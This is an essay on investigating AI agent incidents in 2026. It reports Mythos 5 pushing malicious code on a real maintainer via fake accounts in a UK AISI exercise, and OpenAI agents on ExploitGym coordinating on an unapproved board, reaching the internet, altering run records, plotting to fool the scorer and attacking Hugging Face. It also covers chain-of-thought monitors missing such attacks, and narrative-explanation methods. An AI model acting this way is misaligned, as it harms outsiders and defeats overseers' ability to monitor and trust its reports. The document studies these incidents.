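In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 the exercise of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

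One explanation in the model's chain of thought is that the people it targeted, whom it called "personas", were part of the exercise. But Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model ruling out one method early on because it would mean "causing real-world harm". The model then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine" while continuing the attack. A reader could take any of these statements as what the model believed. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, left open when the model understood that its actions were real.

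The hint studies looked for an influence that the text left out. Here the question is whether a belief cited in the text had any influence.

### Telling the model that its target was real

In October, AISI's researchers published experiments on this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A long run produces more text than a model can read at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They first replaced words that wrongly described real people as simulated, such as "personas". They then made up to 16 further edits. Some supplied facts, for instance that an account was older than the exercise, or that the model had found it only through a keyword search. Others stated outright that the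 attack would affect real people and that the maintainers were not authorised targets.

Starting from each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A second program invented realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16, and counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they gave the model each edited summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

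After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not change, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every run. By the test above, the attack did not depend on a belief that the maintainer was simulated, at least if the model's answers show what it believed while it was acting.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they repeated that the maintainers were real and told the model to leave them alone and undo what it had done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. The other 22 runs show that the model did read its summary and could change its behavior because of it. An explicit order usually stopped the attack, whereas evidence that a real person would suffer, and even a statement that he was out of scope, had not.

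One reason may be that the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps. A model that mostly follows the plan in its own notes would continue regardless of what it read there about the maintainer, until the notes included an instruction to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that people would normally put limits on scope in the instructions rather than in a summary. An experiment that removed the plan from the summary but kept the facts would show how much of the attack came from the plan.

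Another edit bears on the purpose of the attack. It stated that no machine in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the protected data. Mythos 5 attacked anyway, even though Anscombe's objection, "but if you do that, it won't happen", now applied. Either it was not attacking in order to get the data, or it did not take in the objection. The second seems more likely, because when the researchers questioned it during these runs, it answered more and more often that attacking the maintainer would help with its task.

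### Bad arguments for one conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he was simulated. They listed 15 arguments that they judged plainly invalid and counted how often each appeared. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the maintainer must be a planted AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, and since other routes looked blocked, the maintainer must be the intended route. This argument already assumes that the situation is an exercise. In 12% of responses, the model cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was synthetic, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Occasionally it treated a message it had posted to the project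 as evidence.

Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments per answer than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the arguments supported the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues take this one-sidedness as a sign of bias, but some of it would be expected even without bias. Because the maintainer was real, a model arguing that he was real had good evidence to cite and little need for bad arguments. A fairer comparison would include cases in which the target is part of the exercise, to see whether the model ever uses bad arguments to claim that the target is real.

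The change over time is stronger evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 their questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. It had found nothing to justify the change. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those runs and judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, for a link in one, and neither way in six. These verdicts come from a language model, but they don't rely on anything Mythos 5 wrote about itself, because the researchers had removed its reasoning from the record.

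### How the other models compared

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was still clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the rest. A direct question about harm may prompt a model to think about harm when the task does not. In runs where they attacked, the models wrote about possible harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

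The same researchers built 100 simulated security exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and included a tempting but unauthorised way forward through an outsider's software.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it wrote when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
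| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An agent's stated reasons for holding back need testing as much as its reasons for acting. If practical obstacles were what kept GPT-5.5 from ever delivering malicious code, it should attack more often when attacking is easy. The newer Anthropic models wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. They also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a suspicion that appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. A model might hold back because it suspects a test but write only about scope. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

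GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison on the July incident. They point out, though, that its attacks went beyond its instructions even within the simulation.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic had already investigated other incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. At first, the company said the models attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong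 claims about what Claude believed".

For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers read the models' chains of thought, questioned the models, examined their internal activations, and reran them from chosen points with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. Several times, when it saw signs that the environment was real, it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. The researchers also showed the evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the same model, which knew nothing of the attack. The fresh copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task made it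 less likely to do so.

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of its exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its stated reason therefore passes the test that Mythos 5's fails, even though the assumption was false and the model had almost never questioned it. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. The realisation may well explain why the model stopped that time, but it would not reliably stop the model again.

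Anthropic and AISI both published assessments of the AISI incident on 23 October. The two teams analysed the incident separately but discussed their findings as they went, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

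Both teams found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, and both concluded that the evidence it had did not support its claims about simulation. They differ on the newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests that these may have behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. In September, Anthropic had credited training for a fall in biased reasoning. It had some evidence for this, since adding more alignment exercises reduced such reasoning on a separate test. But that evidence concerns how models reason, and AISI is unsure whether they would attack if they did not suspect a test.

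In Anthropic's reruns of the software package case, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence was unambiguous that it was on the real internet. In AISI's replays, 16 edits, some of them quite blunt, did not stop it. The incidents and the edits were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But Anthropic's result means that Mythos 5 was not wholly indifferent to whether its targets were real.

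### Motivated reasoning and its rivals

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", while Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning". Psychologists use the first term for people whose wishes influence what they conclude. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that such people still try to look rational, and draw the conclusion they want only if they can find a respectable justification for it. On this account, Mythos 5 would have been more likely to conclude "the maintainer is simulated" because that helped it finish the task, and the conclusion would then have allowed it to continue the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

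The AISI experiments support the first half of that account better than the second. The model reached the convenient conclusion by bad arguments. But when the edits led it to say that the maintainer was real, it attacked just as often, so it apparently did not need the justification to attack. A person who admits an act is wrong and does it anyway is not engaging in motivated reasoning at that moment.

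A simpler account is that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. The belief had some basis, because the network it was attacking was simulated and security exercises often include invented people. The main evidence against this account is the model's answers under questioning, but the model may not believe the same thing when it answers a question as when it works on a task. Perhaps it believes the maintainer is real when asked, but the long history of an attack in progress leads it to believe the opposite during the task. Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the model also fits a stubborn but sincere belief. However, fresh copies read the same evidence correctly, so anyone who defends this account still has to explain why the model held on to its belief so stubbornly. A bias towards finishing the task could explain this, and would make the belief both sincere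 and motivated.

Training might instead have left the model with a habit. If most of the security exercises it saw in training were simulated, "this is part of the exercise" was nearly always true, and the model may produce that sentence and some supporting arguments whenever a task looks like such an exercise. It could do this without any wish to finish the task. To test which explanation is right, researchers could set an exercise in which the convenient conclusion is that the target is *real*, for instance by awarding points only for finding flaws in live systems. A model acting from habit would still call its surroundings simulated, while a model that wanted to finish the task would start arguing that they were real. Neither team reports such an experiment.

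Järviniemi and colleagues suggest an explanation that combines habit and motive. Training may have rewarded models for reasoning towards whatever conclusion let them complete the task, whether or not the evidence supported it. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its own training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. It takes this as a sign that its training exercises do not directly reward the behaviour. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, though the tendency could have arisen earlier and persisted.

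The most deflationary account is that the sentences about simulation had no effect on the attack. The model was going to attack anyway, and the text around the attack resembled what someone in that position would write. This fits the runs in which it attacked without mentioning harm, and its remarks that the next step would work whether or not the situation was simulated. It also suggests another explanation for the drift over time. If a model is asked whether someone is real after attacking him for thirty turns, the whole attack is in its context, and it may infer that he is simulated because it would not otherwise be attacking him. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choices in much the same way, by asking what would make such a choice sensible.

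The edits to the summary can't show whether the sentences calling the maintainer simulated affected the model's behavior, because they changed what the model read before it began to reason. To test this, researchers would have to edit the reasoning itself. They could delete each of those sentences, or insert one saying that the maintainer is real, and let the model continue from there. If the attack rate stayed the same, the sentences had no effect on whether the model attacked, even if the attack depended on the planning elsewhere in the chain of thought.

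Evidence from inside the model could also help. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, Anthropic's researchers also gave the model a calculation it could not do, along with an answer suggested by a user. They could trace the model's motivated reasoning as it worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate figure that would produce it, though the problem was only a few steps long. For Mythos 5 and the software package, Anthropic reports only weak signs that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state.

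Whichever account is right, the justifications can mislead the models that developers use to read chains of thought and flag dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found that its monitors of this kind would have missed the software package attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Its newer monitors that can block actions during a run did catch the behaviour. A monitor would be harder to mislead in this way if it gave less weight to what an agent writes about its surroundings and more to what the agent does.

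AISI's researchers do not claim to have settled the cause. They rely heavily on the model's own chains of thought and answers to questions, and they see no clear way to verify either. Their evidence for the role of training is indirect. Järviniemi and colleagues say investigators would need more experimental data and information about how Anthropic trained the model to decide with confidence, and they recommend that people with detailed knowledge of the training take up the question. Anthropic has that knowledge, and its September search of its models and training data found no single root cause. AISI is now giving the transcripts of its own incident to METR, which investigates the behaviour of AI models, for an independent review.

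## Explaining an action by the story that led to it

Investigators who can't rely on an agent's stated reasons can still work out what it did and what happened to it, in order. Suppose they find four events in the cloud agent's execution trace: the finance team asked for savings, the agent listed the servers, it updated a software package, and it deleted the servers. To turn this list of events into a story, the investigators have to add that the request led the agent to look for idle servers, and that what it found led it to choose these ones. They also have to leave out the update, which made no difference. The story therefore makes claims that aren't in the list, about which events mattered and what they caused.

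Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, notes that when the police ask a suspect to "tell his story", they want him to explain the blood on his shirt. He then asks whether stories explain the way scientific theories do, or give people some other kind of understanding.

### When a story explains

Carl Hempel gave the strictest answer in a 1942 article on history. According to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), he held that to explain an event is to derive it, with certainty or with some probability, from general laws and statements of fact. Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), set out the pattern for science in general:

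$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

The $C$s are particular facts, the $L$s are general laws, and $E$ is the event to explain. For the deletion, the facts might be the instruction to cut the bill, the permission to delete and a log with no sign of use. The law would be something like "Agents of this kind, given such an instruction and such a log, nearly always delete the servers." Hempel thought historians usually offer only an "explanation sketch", a rough indication of the laws that needs further research to complete. Critics replied that historians mostly have no laws to complete it with. The firm is in a better position to find a law, since it can rerun its agent and count how often it deletes the servers.

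But a regularity isn't enough to explain an action. If the agent updates the software package in every run, it's just as true that agents that update this package and find idle servers delete them. The update fits Hempel's pattern but doesn't explain the deletion. The interventionist view, which Siegel describes in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* as a dominant approach to scientific explanation, deals with this problem. On this view, X explains Y if intervening on X can predictably produce, prevent or alter Y. The agent would still delete the servers if it skipped the update, but probably not if the finance team withdrew its request, so the story should include the request and leave out the update.

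Siegel distinguishes explaining something with a model from understanding it, which he connects with being able to follow events as a narrative. For example, an engineer's model might correctly predict how every change to the account would affect the deletion, but the colleague who lost her data could read it and still not see how this happened to her.

Two American philosophers defended narrative as a form of explanation in its own right. Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that a narrative explains a change. Its beginning and end describe something before and after the change, and its middle describes what happened in between. For example, if an account had 40 servers on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, the middle has to explain the drop. Danto didn't reject general laws. We can use general knowledge to work out what kinds of event could fill the middle (a deletion,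 a hardware failure, a billing error), but we need evidence about this account to know which one did.

Louis Mink thought that understanding a narrative means grasping many events together, as someone in an aeroplane sees a whole river at once. On his view, the explanation lies in the whole arrangement of events and can't be separated from it as a law or a conclusion. This makes stories hard to check. One investigator might begin with Monday's request and tell a story about an agent that took its instructions too far. Another might begin a year earlier, when an administrator gave the agent permission to delete things, and tell a story about carelessness. Every sentence in both stories can be true, and reruns of the agent can support every causal link, but no rerun will show where the story should begin. Mink himself saw that it is hard to say what makes an arrangement true.

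Velleman worries that stories can satisfy people without explaining anything. He argues that a story follows a familiar emotional pattern to an ending that settles how the audience feels about the events, and that the audience may mistake this feeling for knowledge of how the events came about. Aristotle gives the example of a man who murdered Mitys and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. The murder didn't cause the fall, but the two events make an excellent story. People at the firm might likewise say that managers ignored the warnings, gave the agent more and more access, and finally lost the data. But if the agent would have deleted the same servers with its original access, the added access doesn't explain the deletion.

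### Story and purpose

"To cut the bill" already explains the deletion by its purpose. There are at least three views of how a story relates to such explanations, and a short example from an agent's work can test each one.

The simplest view, that a story is a chain of purposes in order, holds only for runs in which nothing unexpected happens to the agent. Suppose a firm asks an agent to make a web page load faster. The agent installs a measuring tool to find the slow part, measures the page to see which files are large, and compresses the images to make them load sooner. Listing these purposes tells the story. But if the agent installed the tool twice because the first download broke off, the purpose can't explain why there were two installations, since both had the same one. The story also has to include the broken download, which nobody intended.

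Another view is that a purpose explains nothing without the circumstances that a story supplies. This is too strong, because whether the circumstances are needed depends on which alternative we are asking about. Suppose an agent told to book the cheapest flight to Rome picks an economy seat on a flight from an airport two hours away. Its aim of getting the lowest fare explains why it chose economy over business, but doesn't explain why it chose that airport until we learn that the local flight had sold out. A story can also include circumstances unknown to the agent. If the airline had instead hidden its local flights from automated visitors, a story could explain why the agent never saw them, but the agent's beliefs and aims could not.

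The third view is that a story can explain an outcome that no one aimed for. Suppose two agents share a disk. One writes a sales report whenever it finds a certain folder empty, and the other moves every file in that folder to an archive. By morning the archive holds 40,000 copies of the report and the disk is full. Each step had a purpose, but neither the agents nor the people who started them aimed to fill the disk. The story explains the full disk by describing how each agent kept creating work for the other. It also passes the interventionist test, since stopping either agent would have prevented the problem. A defender of purposes can point out that the story consists of purposeful steps, but anyone who insists that the outcome itself had a purpose would have to invent someone who wanted the disk full.

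The example of the two agents seems to show conclusively that a story is more than a list of purposes in order. Investigators still need purposes, though, because they explain why each agent kept going.

### From a robot's log to an answer

Researchers have built software that produces such stories from the records of an agent's run. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programmers write out their beliefs, goals and plans. Its example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner but must refuse once he passes a daily limit.

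Yan and colleagues extended the interpreter for Jason, a programming language for AI agents, so that it records each new perception, change of belief, choice of plan and action. A second program sorts these records into events at a chosen level of detail: the implementation level for programmers, the design level for people who plan the system, or the domain level for its users. It builds higher-level events from patterns of lower-level ones. For example, "plan selected" followed by "intention created" becomes "new intention". Each type of event has a sentence template with blanks for the details, and the completed sentences, in order, form the narrative. When the user picks a sentence and asks why that event happened, the program returns only the earlier events that it links to that event.

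Yan and colleagues define a level as $L_i = \langle E^i, b^i, \rho^i \rangle$. $E^i$ contains the types of event at that level, $b^i$ connects each event to the lower-level events it summarises, and $\rho^i$ connects each event to the events that explain it. At the design level, $\rho$ connects an action to the intention behind it, and that intention to a goal. The table shows what happens when the owner has reached his limit.

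| Level | The refusal as a narrative | Answer to "Why did it refuse?" |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Goal created, plan selected, message sent, goal removed | The goal of getting the owner a beer |
| Design | New goal, no plan applies, new intention to handle the failure, message sent | The intention to handle the failed goal |
| Domain | The owner asks, the robot finds that he has reached the limit, it refuses | The daily limit |

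Only the last answer would satisfy the owner, but the prototype can't yet produce it, because someone would first have to write down the relevant events and causes for that household. At the two lower levels, the program traces actions back to goals, but the robot refused because of a circumstance, the owner's tenth beer. The implementation-level narrative ends with the goal of getting him a beer marked as "achieved", though he got none.

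Yan and colleagues require the levels to agree. If one event explains another at a higher level, the lower-level events behind the first should explain those behind the second. Their rules don't quite meet this requirement, since the implementation level goes straight from the action to the goal, skipping the intention.

The method does better with one of the programming errors, in which a programmer forgets to make the robot register a delivery, so it orders more beer when it should be serving some. The ordinary output shows two deliveries and no reason for the second. The narrative shows that the robot chose the plan for when the fridge contains no beer, which points to the missing belief. In another test, the robot tries to take a beer without opening the fridge. The narrative shows that the action failed but not that the door was shut, because the logger records the agent and not its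 surroundings. Users also can't ask why the robot did not do something.

An advantage of BDI agents is that their goals actually cause their plans and actions. The interpreter starts a plan in response to a goal, so a narrative that connects the goal, plan and action describes what produced the action. In a short summary under the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) suggest extending the framework to agents built on language models by adding a level of beliefs and goals on top. But whoever builds that level would first have to decide which goals to attribute to the model.

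They have also not yet tested the tool on users. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version in which the agent narrates in the first person, with sentences such as "I gave up desire...", partly so that readers can identify with it. Velleman's worry applies here, since identifying with the narrator may make an account more convincing without making it more accurate.

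### From a language model's trace to a narrative

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) starts from execution traces that contain no explicit goals or plans. Its method turns each trace into a structured report, then turns the report into a narrative.

1. A program converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps and labels each piece of text as, for example, a tool input, a tool output or a reflection. This keeps what the agent wrote apart from what its surroundings returned.
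2. A language model splits the request into requirements that someone could check separately, such as finding A's birth year and finding B's.
3. At each step, the model judges whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence in the agent's own writing and in the tool outputs, and it must point to the passage it relies on.
4. Ordinary code discards judgements whose pointers don't fit and labels each requirement according to what remains.
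5. A language model writes the narrative from the report alone, without seeing the trace.

The label depends on whether the agent acts as if the requirement is settled, whether its own writing supports that, and whether a tool output does. These three yes-or-no values give eight combinations, four of which count as mismatches. If the agent answers without any evidence of B's birth year, the label is "Ungrounded". If a search has returned the year but the agent keeps looking for it, the label is "Missed External Evidence". If the agent answers after only writing the year in its notes from memory, the label is "Self Grounded", which doesn't count as a mismatch. Similarly, "Nobody uses these servers" in the cloud agent's chain of thought could count as support for the deletion even if it was false. "Self Grounded" is therefore best read as a warning, because such statements can be unreliable.

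Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces. Three agents had each attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and two of them had also each attempted 100 from HotpotQA, where answering means combining facts from several articles. One set of GAIA traces came from the published collection TRAIL, and the researchers produced the rest. They compared their method with two simpler ones that used the same language model. The first had the model fill in the whole report in a single attempt, then gave that report to the same narrator. The second had the model summarise the raw trace directly. The full method produced a summary for every trace, but the direct method produced none for 99 of them, even with 20 attempts at each, partly because some traces were too long for the researchers' free access plan.

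A human annotator also wrote a reference report for each of 32 traces. On average, the full method's reports matched 82% of the reference, while the single-attempt reports matched 6%. This measure is very strict because one wrong detail makes a whole entry count as an error. The ratings of the narratives better reflect what a reader would notice.

| Share of narratives rated positively | Full method | Single-attempt report, same narrator | Direct summary |
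|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the trace (humans) | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Complete (humans) | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Good overall (humans) | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| Good overall (model judge) | 91% | 68% | 83% |

The narratives based on poor reports were mostly faithful but often incomplete. The direct summaries were unfaithful about half the time, yet a language model acting as judge approved of 83% of them overall and rated every one complete. When it could compare narratives with the structured reports, it caught 14 of the 16 that humans had judged unfaithful. This suggests that people who want to check a story should ask for the report behind it, because they may not be able to tell from the story alone what is missing or wrong.

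These ratings cover 86 narratives about only 12 questions, all with definite answers. Vineis and colleagues haven't tested whether the narratives help users make decisions, such as whether to let an agent continue.

### Rankings compared with traces

Developers can instead rank kinds of fault by how strongly they predict failure across many runs. This can help them decide what to work on, but it doesn't show what went wrong in a particular run. Chaduvula and colleagues used a language model's marks for six kinds of fault to fit a simple statistical model that predicted success on 50 airline customer-service tasks. Straying from the user's intent had the most influence on the predictions, followed by losing track of the current situation.

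The same marks show why an incorrect tool call may not explain a failed run, even when it seems the obvious cause. Runs with incorrect tool calls succeeded 70% of the time, and runs without them only 57%. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents making such errors may have been attempting more complicated things. An incorrect call could still have ruined a particular run, but an investigator would need to show this from what happened next.

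Losing track of the situation was a stronger sign of failure. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a "slow failure" in which small inconsistencies build up until the agent can't recover. This is plausible, but each mark covers a whole run, so the marks don't show when anything went wrong or whether it built up. The figures are also inconsistent, since the paper reports 28 successes in the 50 runs but its percentages imply 31.

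On a second set of 33 web tasks, agents chose the wrong tool only in failed runs, which Chaduvula and colleagues interpret as a "fast failure" caused by one bad decision. But only two runs in this set succeeded, so almost any fault could have appeared only in failed runs by chance.

### How stories mislead

People who know how a run ended tend to see everything before it as leading there. Danto noticed that historians describe earlier events in the light of later ones. "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. Similarly, "At step 12 the agent made the mistake that led to the data loss" doesn't describe the information the agent had at step 12. Each link added to a story also makes the whole story less likely to be right, though it may make it more convincing. If a story has five links, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole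 story has only a 59% chance of being right ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

Chaduvula and colleagues reduced this kind of hindsight by not telling the model that marked the faults whether the run had succeeded, although the end of a trace often reveals the outcome. The BDI method limits hindsight because the rules connecting events exist before the run begins. Vineis and colleagues follow the agent step by step, but they infer what the agent treated as settled from its next action. If the cloud agent's next action is to delete the servers, the report may record that it treated their ownership as settled when it never considered the question.

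A story can also mislead by what it leaves out. The BDI tool keeps the full narrative on the screen beside the short answer, and the other method keeps the structured report available, so a suspicious reader can look for omissions. But both tools select events by rules that have gaps. In the tests by Vineis and colleagues, the requirements came entirely from the user's request. For a request to cut the cloud bill, the requirements might be to find savings, make them and report the total. Keeping the colleague's data isn't among them, so a narrative could be faithful to the report and show every requirement as satisfied without mentioning her data. The six faults that Chaduvula and colleagues look for can leave things out in the same way.

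None of these methods can recover a cause that nobody recorded. Vineis and colleagues say their method explains only the behaviour and evidence in the trace. Their reports matched the human reference least well on the TRAIL traces, averaging 64% compared with 90% and 84% for the other two agents. This may be because the TRAIL traces consist mainly of the agent's reasoning and lack explicit tool calls. In Yan and colleagues' kitchen, a sensor on the fridge door would have recorded the missing fact.

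A language model's trace doesn't include the computation that turns its input into its next action, so better logging won't fill every gap. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend attaching checks to an explanation, including replays of the run, but the software they used offers little support for changing an event and seeing what follows. The firm can do this itself by rerunning the agent with one event altered. It should start with the link in the story that it plans to act on. For instance, if it is about to blame the finance team's request, it should first find out whether the agent also deletes the servers when the request is only for a list of possible savings.

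## Purpose and story in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The firm can rerun its cloud agent with one event changed. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face couldn't do this, because OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the attack and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They had to work out from the records why the agents acted as they did. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, did most of this work at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes both the agents' goals and how they came to have them.

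### From an impossible exercise to an attack

On 7 July, after a short pause, OpenAI resumed running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

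Some of the exercises are impossible because the flaw doesn't provide a way in. On the evening of 8 July, an agent working on one of these discovered it could leave notes where other agents would find them, and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing on this message board, which nobody at OpenAI had approved. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also got onto the internet, altered some of the records of their own runs, and organised joint projects to get passing scores on exercises they couldn't solve.

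One of these projects led to Hugging Face. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed that the company hosted a restricted dataset that might be useful. The next day, another agent found working login details that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. About 700 eventually took part. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest.

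### The scorer or the answers

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer would decide whether they had passed, rather than to steal the answers, which is the more obvious explanation. The best evidence is that the agents could already produce the answers about two days before the attack. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any exercise. One of them had also obtained a real flag from its target and confirmed that the computed one matched.

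They didn't simply submit the computed flags, because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had even seen its computed flag, since a scorer searching the transcript would find the flag there. The investigators believe that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into three ways of making a flag look honestly earned: replacing the target program with an easier one, changing the records, and interfering with the scoring itself. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercises had no honest solution, so looking for one would have seemed pointless.

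The investigators also had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive it found in each agent's reasoning, so an agent could have more than one.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
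| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The difference between 97 and 89 is too small to show which motive mattered more. The model also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. But the investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might both contain a solution and show how the scorer had treated that attempt. The flags the agents already had therefore support the investigators' conclusion better than these counts do.

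Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that the logs there "could have novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem". Saying only that it attacked to understand the scorer makes it sound more single-minded than it was.

Another agent, which had taken over much of the coordination from the agent that started the board, had a more definite plan. It hoped that Hugging Face's servers might supply the target programs for the exercises, in which case it could have replaced them with easier ones. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent with that purpose should lose interest on learning that the attack won't achieve it, but the transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of budget.

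### What the purpose leaves unexplained

The agents wanted to understand the scorer, which explains why those that could already compute their flags kept working, and why they wanted records of other attempts. It doesn't explain how they came to want this, or why hundreds of them acted on it within a day. As with the flight to Rome, whether we need to know the circumstances depends on the question. Four circumstances matter here, and the explanation would be different without any one of them.

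ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its exercises are impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these make up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard exercises, since OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason joined the board more often. If every exercise had been solvable, agents could have earned their flags in the intended way and would have had much less need to deceive the scorer. An attack would then need another explanation, such as a general preference for shortcuts.

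The agents believed that the grading checked how they had obtained their flags. They took this belief from the published paper on ExploitGym, and their instructions also warned that they would fail if they used any approach other than the intended one. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed on the first night by submitting their computed flags. If they had known this, they would have had no reason to investigate the scorer, and the incident would probably have ended as ordinary cheating. As with Othello, the agents' belief explains their action even though it was false, and someone who knew only how OpenAI really scored the exercises would find the attack senseless.

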